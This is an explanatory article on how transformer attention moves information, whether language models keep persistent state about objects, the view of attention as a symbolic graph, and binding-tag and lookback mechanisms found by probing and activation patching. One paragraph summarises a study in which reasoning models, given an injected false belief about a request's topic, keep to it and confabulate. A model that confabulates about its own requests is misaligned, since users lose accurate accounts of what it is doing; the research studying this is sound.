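# Implicit symbolic graphs in transformer attention, and whether language models keep persistent state about objects

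## How a transformer handles text, and what counts as state

A large language model is a program that predicts text: given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Nearly all such models use a neural network design known as the transformer. When a model reads a story and then answers a question about it, the answer has to fit the facts as they stand at the end, including facts that the story never spells out. Take this short text:

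> The apple is in Box A. The peach is in Box B. Swap the contents of the two boxes. Box A contains the

The right next word is "peach", although no sentence states that the peach is in Box A. To predict it, the network has to combine the second sentence with the third. Researchers disagree about whether the model keeps a record of each object's location as it reads, and about what form such a record would take. Both questions depend on how a transformer moves information from one word to another.

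### From words to vectors

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word and full stop above counts as one token, the text has 26 tokens, with "apple" at position 2, "peach" at position 9, "Swap" at position 15 and the final "the" at position 26.

At each position the model holds a list of numbers called the token vector, or the residual stream in many papers. It starts as a standard vector for the token, the same for "apple" wherever the word occurs, and each layer adds something to it. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has 34 layers and token vectors of 2,560 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the token vector as a shared channel. Every component reads from it and adds its result to it, so the vector after layer 20 is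 the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added.

In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token vector separately. This means only the heads can move information between "peach" and "Box A".

An attention head multiplies the token vector $h_j$ at each position $j$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To update position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the keys at all positions up to $t$, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

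$$w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_{tj}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. A fourth matrix converts $o_t$ to the length of the token vector, and the head adds the result at position $t$. (Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that word order can affect the match.)

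The weights $w_{tj}$ of one reader sum to 1, so a larger weight on one position leaves less for the others. Suppose that at position 26 some head's query scores 4 against the key of "peach", 2 against "apple" and 0 against each of the other 24 positions. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6 for "peach", 7.4 for "apple" and 1 for each of the others. Dividing by their total, about 86, gives "peach" a weight of 0.63, "apple" 0.09 and the rest 0.28 combined. If the score for "peach" rises to 8, its weight rises to 0.99 and the head in effect copies from that one position. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, describes this as messages passing over a graph that links every token to every other, with the weights as the strengths of the links. But a large weight does not prove that the reading affected the answer. Barez and colleagues point to evidence that attention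 weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

After the top layer, the model converts the vector at position 26 into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. If the computation has succeeded, "peach" gets the highest probability.

### What a position can read

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, in which each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, so the sums above stop at $t$. The vectors at "apple" in the first sentence are therefore the same at every layer whether or not a swap follows. The model can process the swap only at position 15 or later.

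A second restriction is that a head can read only the vectors produced by the previous layer, at its own position and earlier ones. If the model computes the effect of the swap at layer 20 of the full stop after "boxes", later tokens can use that result only in layer 21 and above.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate the problem with the word "bank". In a story about a man with a fishing pole who drives to the bank, the vector at "bank" is ambiguous in the shallow layers and comes to represent a riverbank only in deeper ones. When a later question mentions a cash machine, the shallow layers at the new tokens cannot access that deeper result, and the model may answer as though the man had gone to a financial institution. Newer models make this mistake far less often, but the connections between layers have not changed. Because of these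 connections, a chain of changes in which each result depends on the last is also computed in progressively deeper layers, and the number of layers is fixed.

### The key-value cache, and whether the state is wiped

Models write one token at a time. Once the model has produced "peach", that token becomes position 27, and the network runs for that position. At every layer, the heads at position 27 use the keys and values of positions 1 to 26. The software keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache's size in Gemma 3 4B at about 136 kilobytes per token.

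Later tokens in a transformer read keys and values from all layers of the earlier positions. These can hold the results of a good deal of processing, such as which object a pronoun refers to. No later head reads the output of the top layer, so it influences the rest of the text only through the token that the model picks. People often object that a language model cannot have persistent state because its internal state is wiped after every token and it starts again from the text, but this misdescribes the computation.

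The objection is partly right. The cache saves time, but it depends only on the text and the model's weights, so anyone who has both can rebuild it. Qasim and colleagues had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most probable token. The outputs were identical.

The model also never revises cached entries; it only appends new ones. A recurrent network, an older design, has a single state that it overwrites at each step, computing the new state from the old state and the new input, so it can lose facts. A transformer keeps every fact within its context but has to distinguish the facts that still hold from those that don't. After the swap, the cached entries for "The apple is in Box A" are as readable as before but out of date, and anything that marks them as superseded has to come from later tokens.

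### State, persistence and location

Object-level state is what is currently true of a particular object. In the example, the apple is in Box A and the peach is in Box B after the second sentence, and they have switched places after the third. Mozer and colleagues distinguish retrieving earlier tokens, which attention does very well, from maintaining a state that each new event updates. The two are easy to confuse from a model's answers alone, because if nobody had swapped the fruit, a model could answer by finding "Box A" and copying the fruit mentioned next to it, without maintaining any state.

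A state persists if it stays available after the tokens that established it and stays correct until something changes it. This definition doesn't specify whether the model must carry the state forward or may rebuild it from the earlier tokens each time. How many of the tests below a model must pass to show persistence depends on which reading one takes.

The two readings correspond to rival hypotheses about the box story. The first, update while reading, is that the model revises its representation of the whole situation when it processes the swap, so the vectors just after "boxes" should contain both new facts before any question arrives. The second, assembly at the question, is that the model combines the relevant earlier tokens only once the words "Box A contains the" establish which fact is needed, and it may never compute where the apple is.

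Where the state is stored is a separate question. It might be in the vector of one token, such as the last, or spread over several tokens at one layer. Or perhaps no single token or layer holds it, because the vectors at "peach", "Swap" and "Box A" each hold a part and the model works out that the peach is in Box A only when attention compares them.

### Four tests and the tools for them

Claims that a model "represents" the state of the boxes range from very weak to very strong. Four tests distinguish them: whether the state can be read out of the model's vectors, whether the model uses it, whether the represented state changes when the world changes, and whether the model treats different histories with the same outcome alike.

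To read a fact from a token vector, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector and predicts the fact. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and picks the answer with the highest score. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains one such probe for each of 100 objects, with eight possible answers, which are the seven boxes and "absent". Most of the objects are absent from any one story, so a probe that always answers "absent" would score very well. The paper therefore also reports accuracy on the mentioned objects alone. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that later layers use it. Low accuracy does not show that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. A powerful probe may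 succeed by working out the answer itself. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains: a good enough decoder can find objects in the raw signal from the eye, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, a strong probe with access to all 26 vectors could carry out the swap itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

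Testing whether the model uses the information requires an experiment on the model, and the standard one is the interchange intervention, or patching. (*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat "interchange intervention" and "activation patch" as synonyms, though some authors use the second term more loosely.) Take the box story, with the answer "peach", and a copy of it in which Box B starts with a pear. The experimenter runs the pear version, saves the vector at one position and layer, then runs the peach version and overwrites the corresponding vector with the saved one. If the answer changes to "pear", the copied vector carried whatever made the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the result concerns only what differs between the two texts. The peach and pear versions both include the swap, so patching between them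 cannot locate its effect. That would require a second text that replaces the swap with a sentence of equal length that leaves the boxes alone. Copying a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the answer depends on the original vector. The second test can understate the role of an important component, because backup heads sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

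An ordinary patch alters everything downstream of it. Path patching sends the altered value along a single connection, so only one chosen component receives it. This shows whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head. Repeating this over many connections identifies a circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out a task. Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace groups of attention heads in CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on program code. The method takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible paths. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

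Another limitation of patching is that experimenters usually patch one site at a time and assume the effects would stay the same when several sites change together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much this can miss in an idealised setting, where the connections are linear and the candidate explanations are cubic polynomials in the components' outputs. Patching one site at a time leaves 30.0 percent of the dimensions of the space of explanations untested with two sites, and 71.4 percent with five. The problem may be smaller in practice. When they changed the earlier head in one much-studied connection between heads in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect moved by a median of only 2.62 percent of its usual size. Still, if a state is held in the relation between two tokens and not in either one alone, testing for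 it calls for patching both at once.

The change test guards against mistaking copying for tracking. In a widely used version of the box task, which *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) adopts, a text describes the contents of seven boxes and then 1 to 12 operations on them. If no operation touches the box being asked about, the model can copy the answer from the opening description, so researchers have to break down the results by the number of operations that touch that box. Early evidence for tracking had this problem. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), an influential 2021 probing study decoded the states of objects from a model's vectors, but later work traced most of its accuracy to trivial cases.

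Even a model that handles changes might be following the wording of each story. Two swaps in a row leave the apple in Box A, as if there had been no swap, so a model that tracks the state should treat the two stories alike from then on. It should also distinguish stories that end in different states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures whether models meet both requirements, because checking one next token at a time can be very misleading. The paper gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

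Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted a valid next turn, and probes could apparently read the taxi's location from the models' vectors. Yet the models often failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, the street map reconstructed from their output contained streets that could not physically exist, and their route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The route, map and detour tests use only the models' output, so they cannot locate a state inside the network. Patching can test for the same equivalence internally. If researchers copy the vectors from a story with two swaps into one of equal length with no swaps, the model's later answers about the boxes should not change.

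## The proposal that attention forms a graph of objects and relations

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. One could draw the end of the box story as a graph with a node for each fruit and each box, and an edge marked "in" from the peach to Box A. Henderson (2020), in *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning*, argued that a transformer can represent such structures without containing an explicit graph, with its vectors representing the nodes and attention computing the edges.

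### One vector per entity

The argument starts from the variable binding problem, an old difficulty for neural networks. Suppose a network describes a scene with one vector of four numbers, which stand for red, blue, square and triangle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue triangle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene containing both is their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1). But a red triangle, (1, 0, 0, 1), and a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum shows which properties occur but not which belong together. Logical notation avoids the problem by giving each object its own variable, as in red(x) and square(x), blue(y) and triangle(y). One proposal from neuroscience was that the brain uses timing, with the neurons for "red" and "square" firing together and those for "blue" and "triangle" firing at another moment.

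Henderson's answer for language is to keep a separate vector for each entity and never add them together. A transformer does this because it holds one vector at each position. It also applies the same learned matrices at every position, so whatever it learns while attending to one vector carries over to the others. People who can understand a sentence can also understand it with the nouns exchanged. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for such regularities, but Henderson argues that a network with separate vectors and shared rules can.

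Relations between entities "are not stored explicitly" in Henderson's account. Attention extracts them from pairs of vectors. Word order is the simplest case. The vector at "peach" contains a signal for position 9, and the vector before it contains a signal for position 8. Neither vector records that the two words are neighbours, but a head can detect this by comparing the signals. This saves a lot of storage, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of vectors grows in proportion to it. The 26 tokens of the box story, for example, form 325 pairs.

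Positions come with the text, but nothing about the word "peach" links it to Box B in advance. For an arbitrary fact like this, the lower layers must first write something into both vectors that the higher layers can match. Henderson says a transformer must learn to do this but doesn't specify what it writes. Later experiments on trained models have found the binding tags, which are signals that allow this matching.

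Henderson calls the whole collection a "bag of vectors". Unlike the single fixed-length state of a recurrent network, the bag can hold any number of vectors, so its capacity grows with the text, as it must if longer texts convey more information. The vectors are also interchangeable, meaning that renumbering them changes nothing, because word order enters only through the position signals. (This is not quite true of a decoder-only model, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which also conveys order.) Each vector is either in the bag or not, which divides the representation into discrete units.

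Henderson also suggests a way to read attention weights as probabilities. Treat each vector $x_i$ as an entity that a query $q$ might be about, and suppose that queries about it scatter around $x_i$ in a bell curve. Give each entity a prior probability proportional to $\exp(\frac{1}{2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the query is about entity $i$ is then

$$P(i \mid q) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\right)\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q-x_i\rVert^2\right) \;\propto\; \exp(q\cdot x_i)$$

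The squared length of $x_i$ cancels, which leaves the same exponential that attention uses. On this reading, a weight of 0.63 on "peach" is a 63 percent probability that the query concerns the peach. The prior is chosen to produce this cancellation, and Henderson presents the model as only one possibility.

The argument's weak point as an account of objects is that its entities are tokens. "Box A" occurs twice in the story, at positions 5 and 6 and at positions 23 and 24, so one box corresponds to four vectors. Henderson acknowledges that the text determines the number of vectors and that the model cannot change it. A graph over tokens becomes a graph over objects only if something links the mentions of each object.

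### Attention weights as edges

Three years later, Henderson, Mohammadshahi and colleagues (2023) put the claim more strongly in *Transformers as Graph-to-Graph Models*, calling attention weights and the edges of a graph "effectively the same thing". They add that the weights are not part of the model's hidden representation. Each layer outputs only vectors, and the next layer computes new weights from pairs of them.

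They support the claim with a modified transformer that takes a graph as input and predicts another. To feed in an edge between tokens $i$ and $j$, they add two terms to the attention score:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot a_{ij} + b_{ij}\cdot k_j\right)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are learned vectors that depend on the edge's label, such as "subject of". A classifier predicts each edge from the two tokens' final vectors. In one experiment, the model predicted the grammatical structure of newspaper sentences one link at a time. When the links it had already predicted were included in its input, the share of words it attached and labelled correctly rose from 89.7 to 91.1 percent. Starting from BERT, a pretrained transformer that uses context from both directions, raised this to 93.7 percent.

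Another experiment addressed the missing step between tokens and objects. The model had to label every pair of tokens as unconnected, as parts of the same mention, or as mentions of the same entity. It scored 80.5 on the standard measure, compared with 79.6 for a comparable system built on the same pretrained model.

These results show that attention can use explicit edges and that pairs of vectors hold enough information to recover them. But people had annotated the edges in the training data. Henderson and colleagues infer from the gains with BERT that a transformer learns the same mechanisms from ordinary pretraining, without annotation. That may be right, though pretraining also gives a model better vectors for individual words, which would raise the scores too.

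Joshi reaches a similar identity by starting instead from graph neural networks, which are designed for data such as molecules. Each node in these networks receives a message from each neighbour, combines the messages, and computes a new vector from the result and its old vector. In a transformer, the message from token $j$ to token $t$ is $w_{tj}v_j$, the combination is a sum, and the feed-forward block completes the update. A graph attention network, one of the standard designs, uses nearly the same equations but sums only over neighbours specified in advance.

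The equivalence is exact for a slightly simplified transformer, but it holds even if the transformer is untrained and its weights are random, so we can learn little about objects from it. A graph that connects every token to every other contains no information about where the peach is. If a model has a graph of the scene, it must be in the pattern of strong and weak connections.

### What would make the graph symbolic

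The proposal is often stated as a claim about *symbolic* graphs, which require more than connections of varying strength. The nodes must be discrete, so that the apple is one node and the peach is another. The edges must have types, so that "in" differs from "next to". The rules must also apply to any node. For example, if an object is in one of two boxes and someone swaps the boxes' contents, the object is then in the other box, whether it is a peach or something the model has never seen in a box.

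Separate token vectors partly provide discrete nodes, and shared matrices partly provide general rules. Attention heads could supply the relation types. As Joshi points out, each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights, so different heads can specialise in different relations. But the architecture does not restrict a head to one relation.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a type of transformer by hand and showed that it can meet all these demands. The main task is to infer a pattern from a single example. If "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", then "F G V J K L" should become "J K L V F G". The letters are arbitrary, so knowledge of English doesn't help. The network has to infer that V is a divider and that the strings on either side swap places, whatever their length.

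The researchers wrote a program of condition-action rules and a compiler that turns each rule into the weights of one layer. The query and key express the rule's condition, and the value carries out its action. The researchers divided every token vector into compartments for information such as the token's position, its symbol and the slot it fills in a pattern. Each vector in their simulator has 41 compartments of 96 numbers. One rule finds the token just before the current one and copies its symbol into a compartment for "previous symbol".

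Each compartment contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so multiplying a query by a key counts the compartments on which they match. If the query specifies three compartments and a key matches two, the normalised score is 2/3 and that token gets no attention weight. The leftmost token with a full match, a score of 1, gets all of the weight, so an edge in this network is either present or absent.

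The network got all nine hand-written test prompts right, and all of the first 1,000 examples in each of four larger test sets. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their rule language can express any computation a computer can perform.

This settles a question of principle, which the paper describes as one of "computability, and not learnability". The construction also changes the architecture. Besides all-or-nothing attention, the network has only one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, and it can repeat a group of layers until a condition is met. When it writes a new symbol, it copies nearly the whole top-layer state of the last position into the bottom layer of the next one, whereas an ordinary language model passes only the chosen token from its top layer back to its bottom layer. So the hand-built network carries state forward by design, and whether ordinary models have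 this kind of state is disputed.

Training does not reliably produce the same program, either. Networks that learned the task from examples performed poorly on test sets that departed from their training data, while the compiled network made no errors on them. Trained language models do show some evidence of symbol-like processing. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) reports that heads in early layers convert tokens into abstract variables according to the relations between them. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and later heads look up the token for the predicted variable. This division of labour resembles the one in Smolensky and colleagues' work, but the task was to complete abstract patterns, which doesn't require keeping track of objects that change.

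### How sharp an edge can be

Trained models use softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights, and softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1. How close an edge comes to 1 depends on the length of the text. Suppose that a tag at the reading position matches a tag at "peach", which gives that token a score of 4, while all other tokens score 0. With $n$ tokens in total, the weight on "peach" is

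$$w = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + (n-1)}$$

Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the weight among 4 tokens is 54.6/57.6, or 0.95. Among 100 tokens it is 54.6/153.6, or 0.36, and among 1,000 it is 0.05. The tags match as well as before, but with 100 tokens, nearly two thirds of what the head reads comes from the other 99. A weight of 0.95 among 100 tokens requires $e^s = 19 \times 99$, so the score $s$ must be about 7.5.

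| Tokens | Weight on the match at score 4 | Score needed for a weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 14.5 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves the general result that if the scores of $n$ tokens all lie between a fixed minimum $m$ and maximum $M$, no weight can exceed $e^{M-m}/n$. Every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The paper also shows that scores have such bounds in transformers with a finite vocabulary. According to *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), the limit applies whether heads select tokens by position or by content.

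How much this matters in practice is less clear. The required score rises only with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase, and a model may learn to produce large scores. A weight of 0.36 may also be enough, because each of the other 99 tokens gets only 0.0065, and their values will largely cancel if they point in different directions. Near matches are a more serious problem for a model that tracks objects. If ten of the other tokens have similar tags and score 3, the weight on "peach" falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and those ten tokens together get 0.58.

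*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives exactly zero weight to tokens that score far enough below the best one. A head that uses α-entmax can keep the same weights no matter how many irrelevant tokens come in between. This brings attention closer to the discrete edges of the hand-built network, but the standard models discussed here use softmax.

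### Which weights count as edges

Each attention head in each layer of a model has its own attention weights, so building a single graph requires combining them, and the result depends on the method. *HalluZig* (2026), which uses attention graphs to detect false statements in a model's output, averages the heads in each layer and keeps the largest weights. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) has the same aim but keeps an edge if any head in any layer gives it a weight above a threshold. Suppose one of four heads gives "peach" a weight of 0.95 and the other three give it zero. The average is 0.24, so a cut-off of 0.3 removes the edge from the averaged graph but not from the other. This is not a problem if the graph only has to help a classifier, but a graph meant to show what the model knows also partly reflects the researcher's choices.

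The weights also depend on which token is attending. The full stop after "boxes", at position 22, has different weights from the final "the", at position 26. The link between "peach" and the first "Box A" can form at position 9, but only tokens from the swap onwards can connect the peach with its new box. The key-value cache stores the keys and values but not the edges, which exist only while a token is attending. The graph proposal is therefore compatible with both update while reading and assembly at the question, since the right connection might first form at either position 22 or position 26.

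Some heads produce patterns that resemble a graph. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) gave models a graph as a list of edges. In certain middle layers of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and other models, heads connected the tokens of edge descriptions that start from the same node. This is suggestive, but the text spelled out the edges, and a head that only matches repeated names might produce much the same pattern. Different experiments are needed to test whether models also build a graph when they see only random walks through it.

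Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, shuffled the tokens' vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. This is a further reason for caution in interpreting such maps. They also found that a token's vector had changed greatly by the middle layers, because each layer mixes in material from other positions. They conclude that one cannot treat the vector at "peach" in a deep layer as standing for the word "peach". Henderson's proposal requires the vector to change so that it can take on a tag or a location, but if it takes on too much from its neighbours, it stops being a node for one thing.

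### Whether a large weight matters

Even a stable, sharp weight might have no influence on the answer. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in length. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a value of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight.

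Attention heads in language models often put large weights on short value vectors. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is, a pattern called the attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines one such head in Gemma 7B, which responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing even though this edge is the heaviest in its graph.

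Researchers argued over what attention weights reveal before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with an attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They found little support for either expectation. On film reviews, the correlation between the weights and a standard measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On three sets of questions that required the model to find one, two or three supporting facts, it was between 0.17 and 0.30. In one negative review, the model put a lot of weight on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

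The correlations were much higher, about 0.65 on the film reviews, in simpler networks that process each word separately before attention. This makes sense because in a recurrent network the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on the vector isn't a weight on that word alone. The same applies to transformers, which mix their vectors at every layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights as the rest of the network trains, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text. Finding other weights that give the same answer doesn't show that the model's own weights are arbitrary. Attention also hardly mattered on some of the datasets. On one set of news articles, giving every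 word equal weight lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

They also tested whether the weights carry information by taking them from a trained network and imposing them on a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 with the trained weights and 0.863 with equal ones. It scored 0.700 with substitute weights, which were trained to differ from the originals while preserving the network's predictions. In one of the four datasets, hospital notes on anaemia, the substitutes did as well as the originals. Trained weights therefore usually carry information about which words matter, though a different set can sometimes work as well. The weights can suggest an edge in the proposed graph but cannot establish it.

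Both papers studied recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, examined the same question in decoder-only models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the weight on these tokens by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters predicted text no better or worse than before. A 3-billion-parameter Llama seemed to get slightly worse, and in a fourth model gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The experiment was limited in scope. All the models were small, the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, and they strengthened the links to function words in all heads at once. Strengthening a single head's link to "peach" could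 have a different effect.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a more targeted experiment, which blocked attention to the token naming the topic of a request in two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. When no position could attend to that token, the models lost the topic in every generation. They never lost it when the same total attention weight was blocked to random tokens instead. The positions just before the answer accounted for only about 6 to 8 percent of all attention to the topic token, yet blocking their links alone produced most of the effect in the 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers injected a false belief about the topic, attention to the true topic token increased, but blocking it made no difference, and the models kept to the injected topic.

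Some researchers have responded by defining edges by their causal effects. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), an edge in an "attribution graph" measures how much the vector at one position and layer contributes causally to the vector at another. The graph therefore needs a separate node for each position at each layer. In a model with 34 layers, such as Gemma 3 4B, the box story would have 884 nodes, while the drawing of two fruits and two boxes has four. Reducing the large graph to the small one requires knowing which vectors concern the same object.

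## How a model ties an object to its properties and finds them again

Without the swap, the apple stays in Box A and the peach stays in Box B throughout the box story. To name the peach's box, a model must still pick B over A, although the cache contains both letters. Henderson's proposal requires the lower layers to write something into the vectors at "peach" and "B" that higher layers can match. Since 2023, experiments on trained models have revealed much of what the lower layers write and how attention uses it.

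### Binding tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model numbers the pairs in a text and adds a vector for the number to both members of each pair. In their main task, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. On their hypothesis, the vectors at "Alice" and "France" are sums:

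$$h(\text{Alice}) = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(1), \qquad h(\text{France}) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the words, and $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ are pair 1's binding tags, which the paper calls binding IDs. "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the tags of pair 2. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention heads match the tags. If so, the two tags of a pair need only be similar after a head's query and key matrices transform them.

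If the hypothesis is right, an experimenter can move a tag without moving the word. To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They added this average difference to the vectors at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should swap the two tags. They did the same with the names. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, still gave the answer that was correct for the original text.

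| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A score near zero means that the model consistently placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Guessing between the two countries would have scored about 0.5. Exchanging both sets of tags made them match again and restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect, so general damage to the vectors does not explain the result.

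The tags are also more than the position signals that every token has. Feng and Steinhardt altered those signals so that, to attention, the two names had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. Doing the same to the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general preference for later words.

The tags are partly independent of the subject matter. With three pairs, where guessing would score 0.33, the model scored 0.88 with tags from the capitals task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes. It scored only 0.47 with tags from a task with short biographies. All sufficiently large models in two families used the mechanism, and it worked more reliably in larger ones. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound words in another way.

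Later work found that the tags encode the order in which objects and properties appear. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) recounts a 2024 study that found a small set of directions in the vectors representing this order. In that study, changing a vector along those directions tied the object to a different property. Many papers therefore use the term "order IDs". Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B passes on order information in the same directions whether a sentence states what a box contains or describes putting an object into it.

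### Addresses and pointers

Exchanging tags shows that the tags determine the answer, but not where the model writes them or how they reach the end of the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answered about 95 percent of such questions correctly, and the main experiments used 80 cases that it got right.

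Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information, such as an order tag. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, alongside content the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head computes a query from the pointer at the later token and a key from the address at the earlier one. Because both copies have the same source, the query and key match, and the head fetches the content.

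The question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

1. While reading the story, the model copies the tags "second character" and "second object" to the token "coffee", which also has a tag of its own, "second drink".
2. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up the same character and object tags, and attention moves these to the final token.
3. A head at the final token matches them with the copies at "coffee" and fetches the tag "second drink".
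4. Some layers later, that tag serves as a pointer in its turn. It matches the "second drink" tag at "coffee", and a head fetches the word itself.

While the model processes the story, it has no information about which question will follow. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this makes it useful to store addresses alongside anything that might matter later.

Patching the final token provides the clearest evidence. In a second story, Carla first fills a cup with tea, and Bob then fills a bottle with water. The question is the same, so the answer is "tea". When the researchers copied the final token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the drink. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is the first drink in the coffee story but wrong for both stories. The copied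 vector came from a story in which the first drink was the answer, so at those layers the final token evidently contains a pointer to the first drink, not the drink itself. An earlier version of the paper by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues reports that replacing only 9 of the vector's 8,192 dimensions was enough to redirect the answer.

The researchers located the addresses in another experiment. They reversed the order of the two sentences and copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story into the original, each onto the same word. This changed only the words' order tags. At layers 33 to 38, it flipped the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

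They also replaced the vectors at the characters and their containers, where the tags originate, with vectors from a story in the other order. At layers 20 to 34 the answer flipped, but only if they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the change reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the answer stayed the same when they exchanged both sets of tags.

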